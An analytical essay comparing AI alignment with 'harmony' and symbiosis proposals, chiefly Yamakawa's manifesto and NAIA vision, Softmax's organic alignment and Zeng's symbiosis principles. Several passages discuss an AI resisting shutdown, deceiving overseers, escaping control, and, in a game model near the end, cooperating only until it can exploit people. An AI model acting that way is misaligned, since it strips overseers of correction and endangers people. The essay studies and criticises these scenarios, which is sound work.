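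If alignment is a property of the machine, as in the first row, its makers are responsible for it and can work on it before anybody uses the machine. Harmony can also fail because of what people do. For example, a town that broke every promise it made to an AI would not be in harmony with it, even if the AI had behaved perfectly.

Harmony and value alignment differ less over values than they seem to. Gabriel's sixth target is what an AI morally ought to do, as society defines it. If a society decided that AI systems deserve fair treatment, an AI aligned with its values would aim at something like harmony. But humans would still have set that standard, and they could change it without asking the AI.

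### The loyal machine

Suppose two farmers draw water from the same river in a dry year. One of them owns an AI that always does what he would want if he were well informed. It finds an old clause in the water law that lets him take almost the whole flow at night. When the other farmer complains, it answers each of her letters with forty pages of legal argument, and she loses her orchard.

The AI is well aligned with its owner, and the two may even be in harmony if the AI can argue with him and he listens. But the AI makes the neighbour worse off, and she has no real chance of changing what it does. An AI in harmony "with humanity" would have to be on tolerable terms with her as well.

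The farmer's AI satisfies its owner's informed preferences, the fourth of Gabriel's targets, but it is misaligned under the four-party account because it favours its user at society's expense. Russell also rejected machines that are loyal only to their owners, because they would harm everyone else. He wants machines to weigh the preferences of everyone their actions affect. The farmer's AI therefore shows that harmony differs from alignment with one person, but not that it differs from alignment with humanity. The distinction still matters because the person who pays for an AI has a reason to prefer a loyal one.

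*Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, applies a similar argument to AGI. It argues that systems that always tried to do what their operators wanted would give those operators enormous power, which somebody would eventually abuse. Because the danger comes from obedience, it would remain even if human control of AI worked perfectly. The author later came to think that a good outcome might also require radically slowing AGI development.

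*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) shows how easily the two meanings get mixed up. The paper uses Aristotle's classification of governments to predict how superintelligence might rule. Inoue infers that a single dominant AI would disregard the welfare of others even if alignment succeeded, but later says that successful alignment would lead such an AI to consider the welfare of all humanity, like a philosopher king. The two statements are compatible only if the AI is aligned with its owner in the first and with everybody in the second.

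An AI can serve one side in a dispute and still be in harmony with people. A lawyer argues for only one client, but the result can be fair because the other side also has a lawyer and a judge decides. The farmers could be in the same position if the neighbour had an equally capable AI and a court could keep up with both AIs. Harmony between the farmers and their machines would then depend on the court as well as on the AI's design.

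### The stranger that keeps its word

A hypothetical AI cares only about mapping the sea floor and has no particular concern for human welfare, but it has an agreement with a fishing town. The town supplies electricity, and the AI warns it of storms and keeps its underwater vehicles out of the fishing grounds during the season. When either side wants new terms, it asks for them. The town can cut the power and the AI can stop the storm warnings, but neither has ever broken the agreement.

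This relation meets all four conditions for harmony. Yet the AI is not aligned with the town in Russell's sense, because it does not aim to satisfy human preferences. It would not count as aligned with the townspeople's interests either, because it helps them only as far as the agreement requires.

The case depends on why the AI keeps its word. If it values keeping promises, it shares at least one human value and is partly aligned after all. Tan and colleagues could even call it well aligned, if its agreement sets fair norms for its role. If it keeps its word only because it needs the electricity, the harmony would last until it built its own power station, as with the fungi that become more like parasites when the plant no longer needs their phosphorus.

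A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* raised a related objection on LessWrong: equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving the alignment problem or the control problem, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies spending more on both, and also looks for ways for humans to flourish if control failed. The objection is right about a powerful AI that keeps its word only while it benefits from doing so. But to be a good neighbour, an AI needs only a few human values about how to treat others, such as honesty, restraint and respect for agreements, and it needs to hold them even when it could get away with dropping them. Those are a small part of human values, though nobody knows whether it is easier to give an AI those few than the whole set.

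Agreements also leave gaps. If the fishing town caught fire, an AI that cared about people would send its vehicles to help, whereas the mapping AI might point out that the contract covers only storms. Fuller alignment protects people in situations nobody foresaw, but the developers might give the AI a bad version of human values, which it would then apply to every situation. An agreement that turns out badly does less damage, as long as both sides can still renegotiate.

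### How Yamakawa came to oppose the two

Yamakawa's view had changed by 20 June 2024. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) called for research that starts from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. He still regarded value alignment as important, but no longer thought it would be enough to control an advanced AI completely. At this stage, he treated symbiosis as a backup plan in case value alignment failed. He acknowledged that people might never need the research, because superintelligence might be more than a century away, humanity might decide to stop its development, or someone might find a revolutionary way to control it.

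*Emergent Machine Ethics*, a later paper by Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, draws the contrast much more sharply. They divide AI safety research into a "Control Paradigm", which includes traditional alignment methods such as RLHF, and a "Symbiosis Paradigm". In their summary, values under the Control Paradigm are fixed in advance and pass one way, from humans to AI, while under the Symbiosis Paradigm humans and AIs develop norms together and influence each other.

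This division blurs the difference between control and alignment, since RLHF is meant to change how a system behaves even when nobody is in a position to shut it down. Their criticism that fixed values cannot keep up with changing human ones applies to a list of rules that developers write once and never revise. It applies less well to Russell's machine, which never treats its estimate of human preferences as final. One can extend his model to changing preferences, but this raises the hard question of which changes the machine itself may cause.

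The researchers also continue to use alignment methods, and propose to begin with what they call "value injection" from humans to AI. One technique they mention is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to invent and which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. They disagree with Russell mainly about what happens afterwards. He keeps human preferences as the standard however capable the machine becomes, while Yamakawa and his colleagues treat human values as a starting point from which humans and AIs would form new norms that neither side had chosen alone.

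### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, has a similar complaint about conventional alignment. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* describes the ten-person San Francisco company he founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin to work on what they call "organic alignment". Shear believes the same general principles govern how any group of intelligent learners aligns, whether ants in a colony, people in a team or cells in a body.

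Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another come to share a goal, the healthy development and flourishing of their whole group. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do different work, but both keep the body alive. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which will happen more often the cleverer the AI is. The company therefore calls hierarchical alignment a trap that works best while AI is weak and people need alignment least.

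The off-switch calculation supports part of this argument, because a robot that judges much better than its owner gains little by waiting for permission. But a robot that mistakenly believed it had better judgment would have the same reason not to wait.

Organic alignment has its own dangers. In an exchange reproduced in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear says that failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups, while failures of organic alignment look like cancer. Every member of the group has to keep aligning itself, and each step can go wrong. The other participant asked whether the group could stay stable if attacking were much easier than defending. This is a serious question for AI because one defector with a dangerous weapon might do more harm than a single rogue cell.

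Organic alignment resembles harmony but is not quite the same. Softmax writes that in a successful organism "the 'we' of the cells becomes an 'I'". A body routinely kills its own cells when it benefits from their death, and its cells have no way to prevent this. Such a group can flourish while its members lose their independence, as in the union of a cell and its mitochondria. People who joined an organism with AI would need a further guarantee that they could remain separate, object and leave.

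### Bratton's "After Alignment"

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, criticises alignment for a different reason. In a lecture on 28 June 2023 at Central Saint Martins, an art college in London, he pointed out a contradiction in public debate (Berggruen Institute, *"After Alignment" Lecture by Benjamin Bratton*; transcript published by Antikythera, the research programme he directs). Popular writers on AI ethics complain that AI reflects human society and its biases, while popular writers on alignment complain that AI is dangerously unlike people and want to tie it to human values. Bratton thinks both can be right, but only if alignment also means that society changes in response to what AI reveals and makes possible.

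He would keep the existing work on ethics and alignment, but calls the two together "necessary but insufficient" for guiding machine intelligence over the long term. He says humans should steer AI towards a future in which the planet remains viable, but doubts that making AI resemble people, admire them or obey them will achieve this.

Bratton's position conflicts with Yamakawa's original plan. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative hoped to achieve harmony by making AI resemble people, which Bratton considers neither necessary nor enough. Harmony also concerns how the parties to a relation fare, whereas Bratton judges AI by how it serves the future of intelligence on the planet as a whole. An arrangement could serve that future and still be bad for many of the people in it, so anyone who combines his view with harmony has to add some protection for them.

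### Bidirectional alignment

Researchers who study how people use computers have a more modest version of mutual adjustment. Hua Shen, Tiffany Knearem and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers for *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024). They distinguish aligning AI with humans from aligning humans with AI. The second mostly means helping people understand AI, judge its output critically and change how they work with it. A doctor who learns when to distrust a diagnostic program has adapted in this sense without changing her values.

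*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) also criticises the usual view of alignment as unilateral, because in that view humans transfer their values and knowledge to a machine and constrain its behaviour. The paper argues that influence already runs both ways, since language models affect how people write and make decisions. It proposes that humans and AI create knowledge together, and treats "symbiotic/organic" alignment and bidirectional alignment as parts of one growing idea.

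That grouping includes conflicting views of what AI is. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, treats alignment as a problem of keeping coordination stable between two very different kinds of thinker, and describes a person and an AI as a single unit in which each constrains the other. But it regards the AI as a new cognitive function rather than a tool or a social agent. If AI is part of a person's own thinking, it is not a separate party that can have interests or make agreements.

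*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is closer to the working definition of harmony. It rejects obedience as the basis for coexistence and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which humans and AI develop together while institutions keep the relation reciprocal, reversible, psychologically safe and legitimate. People must also be able to contest what AI does. Reversibility is a useful addition, because a relation can meet the definition's four conditions and later become impossible to leave. However, the paper aims to preserve dignity only for humans.

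### Harmony in Chinese AI principles

Chinese researchers and officials have also written about AI in terms of harmony. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 include one called "Harmony and Cooperation", but it concerns cooperation among organisations, disciplines and countries on governing AI and avoiding a destructive race. Three months earlier in Sofia, Yamakawa had similarly presented harmony as a goal on which rival developers could agree. Another Beijing principle, "For Humanity", is that AI should serve people and conform to human values. China's national governance principles, published in June 2019, begin with "harmony and friendliness" and call in the same passage for AI that fits human values and for harmony between humans and machines, so their drafters evidently saw no conflict between seeking harmony and aligning AI with human values.

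Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead author of the Beijing principles and contributed to the national ones. He went much further in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, written with Lu and Sun, two colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. In it, they imagine a society of humans, animals, plants and AI systems that count as alive. They reserve this status for AGI and superintelligence, and describe today's AI as a lifeless tool for processing information.

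The principles give duties to both AGI and humans. AGI must show empathy, obey the law and respect human privacy. Humans must respect the privacy and dignity of AGI, avoid prejudice against it, and not do to it what they would not want it to do to them. Some of the human duties have an exception for human safety. For example, humans must respect AGI's privacy only if this creates no actual challenge to their safety.

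The contrast with Russell is clearest on survival. His machine gives no weight to its own existence, whereas Zeng, Lu and Sun write that AGI needs to protect its existence as long as it does not endanger that of humans or other intelligent beings. They make an exception for an AGI that has broken the law, if a legal decision then goes against keeping it alive. Suppose a hospital wanted to switch off a law-abiding AGI because a newer one was cheaper. Russell's machine would let the hospital do so if people wanted that. Under the symbiosis principles, the AGI would seem to have grounds to resist. These principles give weight to the AI's interests, but they also make ordinary human control much harder.

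#### Super co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues later tried to combine symbiosis with human authority in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They argue that imposing human values on a superintelligence will not work, because it would be too capable for people to supervise and would have no good reason to keep conventional human values. They conclude that humans and AI should shape the values of their common society together, and that human values will have to change too.

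The proposal has two parts. The first is external oversight, in which automated tools would look inside an AI, find where its values differ from people's and correct them, with humans making the final decision. The second is a moral sense within the AI. Engineers would first give it a sense of self, including an understanding of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and eventually to care about them. Zeng and colleagues want to start while AI is still controllable, and they compare the process to teaching a child.

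The researchers recognise that neither oversight nor empathy would be enough alone. An AI that understands people's thoughts and feelings can help them better, but it can also deceive them better, and oversight might miss the deception. Empathy also might not settle a dilemma in the way people want. They cite early experiments in which empathetic agents put others' interests before their own, but these agents were not superintelligent, and a system that behaves altruistically in a small test may not do so once it has real power.

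A harder problem is that the two aims of the proposal can undermine each other. If AI helps to change human values, the humans who make the final decision may want whatever the AI has taught them to want. Humans and AI would then agree, and an observer could not easily tell whether they had learned from each other or one had manipulated the other. Russell worries about a similar shortcut, in which a machine changes people's preferences because that is easier than satisfying them. Mutual adjustment needs some test of which influences are legitimate, such as whether people could have said no. Zeng and colleagues do not provide one, and a "human-centered ultimate decision" is not enough by itself.

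Zeng and colleagues nonetheless describe the superintelligence they hope for as "fundamentally human-centric". They ask people to change their values, which Japan's official principles do not, but they keep human authority in a way that Yamakawa's mutual alignment may not. They also admit that harmony would not be guaranteed, and they think failure by either side would ruin the relation.

### Who cites whom

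These groups know less of one another's work than their similar vocabulary suggests. Yamakawa and his colleagues list only ten references in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, including Shear, Goldstein and Bloomin's paper on organic alignment and Bratton's "After Alignment", which they describe as the theoretical foundation of the Symbiosis Paradigm. They do not cite Zeng or any research on bidirectional alignment. Zeng and colleagues cite 57 works, none by Yamakawa, Shear or Bratton. The only work on both lists is a paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Both teams also cite Russell, but different works.

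The thinkers the Japanese group acknowledges as closest to it are therefore in California, not Beijing. This is odd, because Zeng has more in common with the Yamakawa of 2017 than either Shear or Bratton does. Zeng runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI, and his symbiosis principles call for AGI that takes its design from natural intelligence and is human-like enough to fit into society. One paper's references don't list everything its authors have read, so Yamakawa's circle may well know Zeng's work.

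If the groups did reach similar conclusions separately, that is evidence against the idea that only Japanese culture could produce them. It is weaker evidence that the conclusions are correct, because Yamakawa, Shear and Zeng all start from the same worry, that people will not be able to direct something much more intelligent than themselves. If that worry is mistaken, all three lose much of their reason to look beyond ordinary alignment.

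## The argument for symbiosis over permanent control

Yamakawa believes that people will not be able to control superintelligence forever, so they should prepare to live with AI that they do not control. His papers and talks from 2019 to 2025 contain an argument for this in five steps:

1. Human control of superintelligence will fail.
2. Superintelligence will come.
3. Human survival will then depend on the superintelligence's ethics.
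4. People can influence those ethics now.
5. People should therefore prepare for symbiosis.

Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. Ordinary value alignment also influences an AI's ethics, so the first four steps might show only that developers should work on alignment harder and sooner. Yamakawa needs the further claim that a superintelligence is more likely to keep good values if it helped form them and gains something from living with people.

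### From keeping the peace to surviving

In 2019 Yamakawa was more worried about what people would do to one another. Technology was putting destructive power into more hands, and humanity had never ended its wars. In a paper reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, he proposed that a society of AI agents should keep the peace. The agents would learn what individuals and groups value, provide them with benefits, arbitrate their disputes, and persuade and educate them. He set three conditions: the AI system must run stably without human help, it must be able to intervene on the basis of common values, and humanity must have some values in common. He suggested the Sustainable Development Goals as those common values.

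Yamakawa examined the condition of stability in a thought experiment. Humans send self-replicating AI agents to make another planet habitable. All the agents share this goal, but each divides it into subgoals suited to its own body and surroundings. Agents with similar subgoals form groups that compete for resources. To prevent a war, a third agent arbitrates whenever two agents disagree, and both must obey its ruling. In an emergency, the system can shut an agent down. Yamakawa thought machines would accept this more easily than people would, because a program can start again from a stored copy.

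He also assumed that the agents never pretend, lie or betray one another. This assumption removes much of the difficulty, and his later work is largely about AI that might do all three.

The main reason to expect betrayal is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals will adopt many of the same intermediate goals. Even without any hostility to people, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot prove anything while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers.

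In his 2024 proposal for "post-singularity symbiosis", Yamakawa made this a premise. He assumed that any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own information and the hardware that supports it, and will probably put consideration for humanity second. People would have to adapt while keeping as many of their current values as they could. He drafted ten principles for doing so, such as passing on human culture and building a decentralised society, and several of them apply "even under the control of AI". The proposal was a plan for surviving AI, whereas in 2019 AI was supposed to save people from one another. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) also includes the well-being of AI among its aims.

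In the same year, Yamakawa proposed mutual alignment and gave a moral and a practical reason for it. The moral reason is that a superintelligence might react to its circumstances with something like pain or discomfort. If so, he argued, people who oppose discrimination should recognise such AIs as a new people with sovereignty and dignity. The practical reason is that alignment research treats superintelligence as a tool to be controlled, which he considers limited. He thinks a good relationship between equals is a more realistic way to reduce the risk to humanity.

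Brain-like AI would help humans and superintelligences understand each other. Its computations would correspond to brain activity, so people could interpret its internal states, including anything like pain or empathy. It could also think almost as fast as a superintelligence. It could show other AIs how humans think, explain the AIs' reasoning to humans, and argue for human survival within a society of superintelligences. Yamakawa also sees it as a successor to humanity. People would recognise brain-like superintelligences as humanity's descendants and support their survival, which would give brain-like AI its own stake in the negotiations.

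### The NAIA vision

Yamakawa (2025) offered a more hopeful hypothesis in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*. This "benevolent convergence hypothesis" holds that advanced AI may arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions. *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, a longer account of the same vision, acknowledges that the hypothesis is unproven and presents it as one possible scenario.

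Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity could die out before AI becomes benevolent. AI may stop needing people for power and hardware before it starts to care about them. People therefore need to make AI benevolent sooner and to survive until then.

The Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA) is a proposed organisation that would monitor AI development, help to prevent human conflicts, and act as a permanent point of contact between humans and advanced AIs. Selected AIs would serve as its special advisers. AIs would have to trust NAIA more than any other human organisation, so that supporting it would benefit them more than betraying humanity.

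The vision includes a good deal of control. NAIA would audit AIs and adjust their permissions based on the results, with kill switches as one possible safeguard. A few rules, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would not be negotiable, but AIs could develop the rest of their ethics more freely. The vision makes this compromise because tight restrictions might give an AI an incentive to "betray" humanity, as a rational response to its constraints rather than out of resentment. Restrictions that are too loose might allow dangerous AIs to multiply.

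This reasoning works for an AI whose goals are roughly compatible with human survival, since it would have less to gain from escaping mild restrictions than harsh ones. If its goals are incompatible, looser restrictions only make it easier for the AI to do harm.

NAIA would also use the possibility of betrayal to discourage war. If national leaders believed that a major conflict might lead AI systems to abandon their human partners, they would have another reason to avoid one. The proposal treats this deterrent as a supplement to ordinary diplomacy. The deterrent could backfire, because a leader who feared desertion might give AI systems fewer freedoms, which the proposal warns against.

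### The manifesto and the people who did not sign it

Yamakawa announced the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto at Interop Tokyo, a technology trade show. Its supporters sign a one-sentence statement of belief in symbiosis.

That sentence mentions neither control nor equality, so people could sign without agreeing that humans and AIs should be equals. The call for "equal coexistence with AI" comes from the announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*.

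The announcement also lists five kinds of activity for supporters. They would encourage the most advanced AIs to respect the well-being of diverse intelligences, build good relations with these AIs, and use them as an "immune system" for society. They would also help people adapt to changes in ethics and, in the short term, suppress human conflicts that harm advanced AIs. The last activity is an odd priority for a human survival plan, but NAIA's reasoning may explain it: an AI that depends on power stations has less reason to stay loyal to people whose wars destroy them.

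Nine people had signed by 10 June 2025, three days before the launch. They included the mathematical neuroscientist Shunichi Amari, the AI researchers Hitoshi Matsubara and Tadahiro Taniguchi, the phenomenologist Shigeru Taguchi, and Mark S. Miller, chief scientist of the software company Agoric. Another was Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville who has written about how to confine a superintelligence safely, so not all the signatories had given up on control.

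Others hesitated. Yamakawa, in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, lists four public meetings that he held between 15 July and 23 December 2025 to discuss their concerns. He wanted people to accept AI as a partner and to stop thinking of the relationship as one between master and servant. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's report on the first meeting, a panel named four barriers to signing:

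- **Speed:** if AI surpasses humans overwhelmingly within a very short time, symbiosis seems unrealistic and domination by AI seems more likely.
- **Religion and culture:** Matsubara thought that people in Christian cultures, used to seeing humans as rulers of the world, find equality with AI hard to accept.
- **Employment:** staff at AI companies may agree privately, but their employers officially describe AI as a tool.
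- **Fear:** humans have never faced a more intelligent being.

The panelists were Yamakawa, Matsubara and "bioshok", a pseudonymous commentator who sits on the Chapter's council. They were explaining other people's reluctance, so their list of barriers is weaker evidence than a survey of people who declined to sign. Three of the barriers concern people's backgrounds, jobs or instincts, which have no bearing on whether symbiosis would work. Speed is a real objection to symbiosis, because trust takes time to build and a sudden jump in AI's abilities might leave no time to build it.

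Participants at the meeting suggested several responses, including better cybersecurity, more direct experience of AI, and a society of many AIs with diverse values, like the "eight million gods" of Shinto. An audience member proposed teaching AI to respect the complexity of life, which has evolved over four billion years. Others replied that nobody could know whether this would work until highly capable AI existed.

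Matsubara also tried to reassure people who regard AI as a tool. Computers are now far stronger than any human at shogi, or Japanese chess, yet professionals train with them and the champion Sota Fujii has brought the game unprecedented attention. Matsubara concluded that an AI can be both a tool and a symbiotic partner. His example shows that people can stay interested in human skill after machines have overtaken it. But a shogi program has no use for resources that its opponent needs, so the example provides little evidence about living with a superintelligence that has a use for resources people need.

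### Why control might fail

Yamakawa and his colleagues give three reasons why people will not be able to keep superintelligence under control. The first is scale. In methods such as RLHF, people judge an AI's answers, but they cannot judge work they do not understand. An engineer can check the calculations for a bridge designed by AI before approving it, but might have no way to check a design that relies on physics no human knows.

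People could, however, use trusted AI systems to check the design for them. Yamakawa's own "immune system" depends on AIs that monitor and restrain other AIs. If AIs can police one another in a symbiotic society, they might also do so on behalf of human supervisors. He could reply that the monitors might escape control or side with the systems they watch, but the same could happen in his immune system. The argument from scale, though strong against supervision by unaided humans, is therefore much weaker against control in general.

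According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Yusuke Hayashi said at the second meeting in July 2025 that he and Takahashi had proved that a theoretically ideal AI would maximise its "empowerment", the range of actions open to it. He concluded that such an AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own objectives. Real AI systems may not resemble this ideal one. If they do, they would presumably also break agreements that limited their options, so the result is as much of a problem for symbiosis as for control. Hayashi himself said that intelligence does not guarantee cooperation, and that people would need an immune system as well.

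The second reason is that human values change, so values that developers fix in advance will become outdated. But people who control an AI can give it new instructions when their values change, which is one advantage of control over leaving an AI to follow its own ethics. Changing values count against control only if the AI will resist correction by the time they change, and in that case people have already lost control for some other reason.

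Finally, many AI agents acting together may behave unpredictably. Kazuya Saginawa, who heads the data-science company bitgrit, warned at the second meeting that one agent's mistake could spread to others like a pandemic, faster than people could react. Regulators might limit how many agents can interact, or cut connections automatically when something goes wrong. The panel discussed an automatic shutdown that would stop a system within ten seconds. Yamakawa's colleagues can reply that such measures will not prevent every cascade. But norms that emerge from interactions among many AIs would also be hard to predict, and Yamakawa's colleagues acknowledge that these norms may not favour symbiosis.

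Yamakawa's case is stronger against *permanent* control. If control had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and it would keep rising. Yet the same calculation applies to symbiosis. A partnership with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year is no safer, unless people are more likely to survive the collapse of a partnership than a failure of control. They might be, if an AI that had left a partnership treated people better than one that had escaped from captivity. Yamakawa would need evidence for this.

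### Whether superintelligence will come

In an August 2024 paper, Yamakawa expected an autonomous superintelligence "within the next decade" and self-sustaining "digital life forms" several decades to a few hundred years later. According to the NDTV opinion column, AI will not necessarily reach such a level, and talk of godlike machines can distract from present harms such as lost jobs and infringed copyright.

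The argument for preparing for superintelligence does not depend on predicting when it will arrive. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of it within their children's lifetime has good reason to support research on living with it, as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. This reasoning more easily justifies preparations that would do little harm if superintelligence never arrived. A research programme would waste little money in that case, but giving today's AI systems authority over people could do great harm.

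A different objection is that superintelligence will come only if people build it. Yamakawa admits that humanity might decide to stop, but thinks this unlikely because countries and companies are competing. If enough people believe that nobody can stop its development, they may not try, and their belief could help make itself true. People can avoid this by supporting a slowdown while preparing in case it fails.

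### What survival depends on

Things could end badly for humanity even if AI systems behaved exactly as their makers intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists dangers other than a takeover by AI, including new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms, and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. In that kind of takeover, the danger would come from an AI that obeyed a dictator perfectly.

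Yamakawa agrees that people are dangerous to one another, and he expects a friendly superintelligence to help by managing humanity's most destructive technologies. He could also reply that if people cannot control superintelligence, no dictator can control it for long. But a dictator might need control for only a few years, and a war could break out before any friendly superintelligence existed. So human survival depends on human politics at least until superintelligence is in charge.

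After that, how much an AI's ethics matter depends on how much power it has. An AI that cannot run its own power stations has a reason to keep people alive, whatever it thinks of them. Yamakawa's third step is most convincing for a superintelligence that no longer needs people.

### Whether people can influence an AI's ethics

Yamakawa defends the benevolent convergence hypothesis with a kind of wager. AI might become benevolent whatever people do, it might become hostile whatever people do, or the outcome might depend on what they do. Efforts to influence AI's ethics make a difference only in the third case, so people should act as if that case were true.

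This is a sensible reason to try, but not evidence that trying will work. A seriously ill patient may take a treatment because nothing else could help, and the treatment may still be useless. The wager also leaves out other options. If AI could never become benevolent, efforts to prevent anyone from building it would matter most.

Yamakawa and his colleagues also suggest that how people treat AI today may shape how a superintelligence sees humanity. A superintelligence could easily learn about this treatment from historical records, but it might not care, just as few people choose their friends based on how those friends' ancestors treated theirs. It might also rewrite the values it began with.

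Instrumental convergence gives Yamakawa a partial answer. A superintelligence that wants to preserve its information may also want to preserve its values, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its present goals. Good values that it acquired early would then last. But values that developers had installed through ordinary alignment would last for the same reason. Yamakawa would still have to show that values formed through dialogue last longer than trained ones, and no experiment with superintelligence can test this in advance.

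### Whether coexistence needs alignment first

On LessWrong, the manifesto's critic wanted alignment or control solved before humans and AI coexisted as equals, while its defender also wanted a plan in case control failed. The defender had in mind a partly aligned superintelligence. In that case, symbiosis might help people avoid an s-risk, a future with suffering on an enormous scale.

The two are partly discussing different scenarios. If a superintelligence is fully aligned, people will be safe without symbiosis, although they may still owe the AI fair treatment. If it is determined to kill everyone, no treaty will help. Preparing for symbiosis could matter most between these extremes, if the AI cares a little about people or wants other things but is willing to bargain. The defender thought the chance of this was "not negligible", depending on one's prior beliefs, but gave no estimate.

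The objection is still a good one in the middle cases. An AI that cares about people a little might still sacrifice them for something it cares about more, so the success of symbiosis would depend on how well developers had aligned it. Alignment work would also make the middle cases more common, by making some AIs willing to bargain that would otherwise have been hostile. Symbiosis is therefore more plausible as an addition to alignment and control than as a replacement for them.

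### Equal terms and a guardian

The NDTV columnist called equality the "sensitive" part of Yamakawa's proposal, because humans want to keep believing they are superior. Equality also fits badly with his other proposals, which for years have given AI authority over people. *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* (Yamakawa, 2018), a conference abstract, argued that technology was changing society too fast for human decision-making, so people must delegate to AI some of the right to set social rules. At the first meeting on the manifesto, Yamakawa proposed that friendly AIs manage catastrophic technologies, and described a transition from government led by humans, through collaboration, to government led by AI.

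Yamakawa goes further still in *Life revolution scenario*, written with Yutaka Matsuo, the former head of the JSAI's ethics committee. The paper proposes that humanity cede "hegemony" to a society of digital life forms so that life can continue. In a related paper, Yamakawa argues that such a society could be peaceful and support human society if people designed it properly.

Humans and AIs could still be equal in the sense that everyone's well-being counts equally. A surgeon has much more power than an unconscious patient, but the patient's life matters as much as the surgeon's. A powerful AI guardian is compatible with "equal terms" in this sense, but not if the phrase means that neither side rules the other.

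In 2017, Yamakawa described a small room where everyone has a bomb. He wants a guardian because, as in that room, somebody has to restrict access to such weapons. Most countries already do something similar by letting the police carry weapons that ordinary citizens may not. But citizens can complain about the police, take them to court and vote for a government that will reform them.

It is unclear whether people could dismiss an AI guardian. If they could, they would keep final authority over it, which is a form of human control. If they could not, their safety would depend on the guardian remaining friendly. Harmony in the working sense also requires that people have a real chance of changing what the AI does, and they would lose that chance. A compromise might divide the authority, so that neither people nor AI could use or release a dangerous technology without the other's consent. Yamakawa's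 plan for decentralised groups of people to lead the transition jointly with AIs would allow this division for a time, but the transition ends with AI in the lead.

A guardian also needs to know what to prevent. At the second meeting, Saginawa asked who, in a society with many beliefs, would judge whether an AI had gone wrong. Yamakawa answered that disagreements about facts should fade as evidence accumulates, while disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. But people also disagree about those rules, such as whether parents may refuse to let an AI teach their children. In 2019, Yamakawa had made a minimum of shared values a condition for AI peacekeeping, but he has not shown that humanity meets it.

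### What people could offer

People can bargain with AI as equals only if they have something it wants. Yamakawa suggested in 2024 that AI might value human culture, human labour and records of human games, like those that helped train the Go program AlphaGo. He also proposed estimating when AI would stop needing humans. When someone at the first meeting asked what humans can offer AI, he answered that AI could learn from the robustness and redundancy that living societies have developed over long periods.

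Most of these goods share the weakness that an AI could copy them once and keep them. It does not need living Go players to study old games, and it could study how ecosystems recover from disasters without preserving human cities. An AI would need human labour continually, but only until machines could do the same work. People might keep producing new art and ideas that interest an AI, though nobody knows how much a superintelligence would give up for them.

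A simple repeated game shows why this matters. In each round, an AI either cooperates with people or exploits them. Cooperating earns it 3 points a round. Exploiting them earns it 5 points once, but people then stop cooperating for good, and it earns only 1 point a round from then on. The numbers are invented, and the points measure how much the AI gets of whatever it wants.

The result depends on the AI's patience, expressed as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), and exploitation is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

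δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A reasonably patient AI will therefore cooperate even if it doesn't care about people at all. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and exploitation 14.

The more the AI can earn alone, the more patience cooperation requires:

| What the AI earns alone, per round | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None: exploitation always pays |

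If the AI can get 2.9 per round without people, then at δ = 0.9 it gets 31.1 from exploitation, slightly more than the 30 from cooperation. If it can get 3 or more, people add nothing, and cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is.

Real AI systems would probably become independent gradually. An AI that expected this could keep every promise for years, then break them all once it no longer needed people. Its record until then would show that cooperation had benefited it, but not whether it cared about anyone. This is a problem for any plan to build trust with AI while it still depends on people.

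Better cybersecurity, which the first meeting recommended, would reduce what an AI gains from exploitation. If that gain fell from 5 to 3.2, an AI that earned 2.9 alone would cooperate once δ reached 0.67, instead of 0.95. But defences are not enough once the AI earns more than 3 alone, because a sufficiently patient AI then does better by ending the relationship, even if it gains nothing from the break itself.

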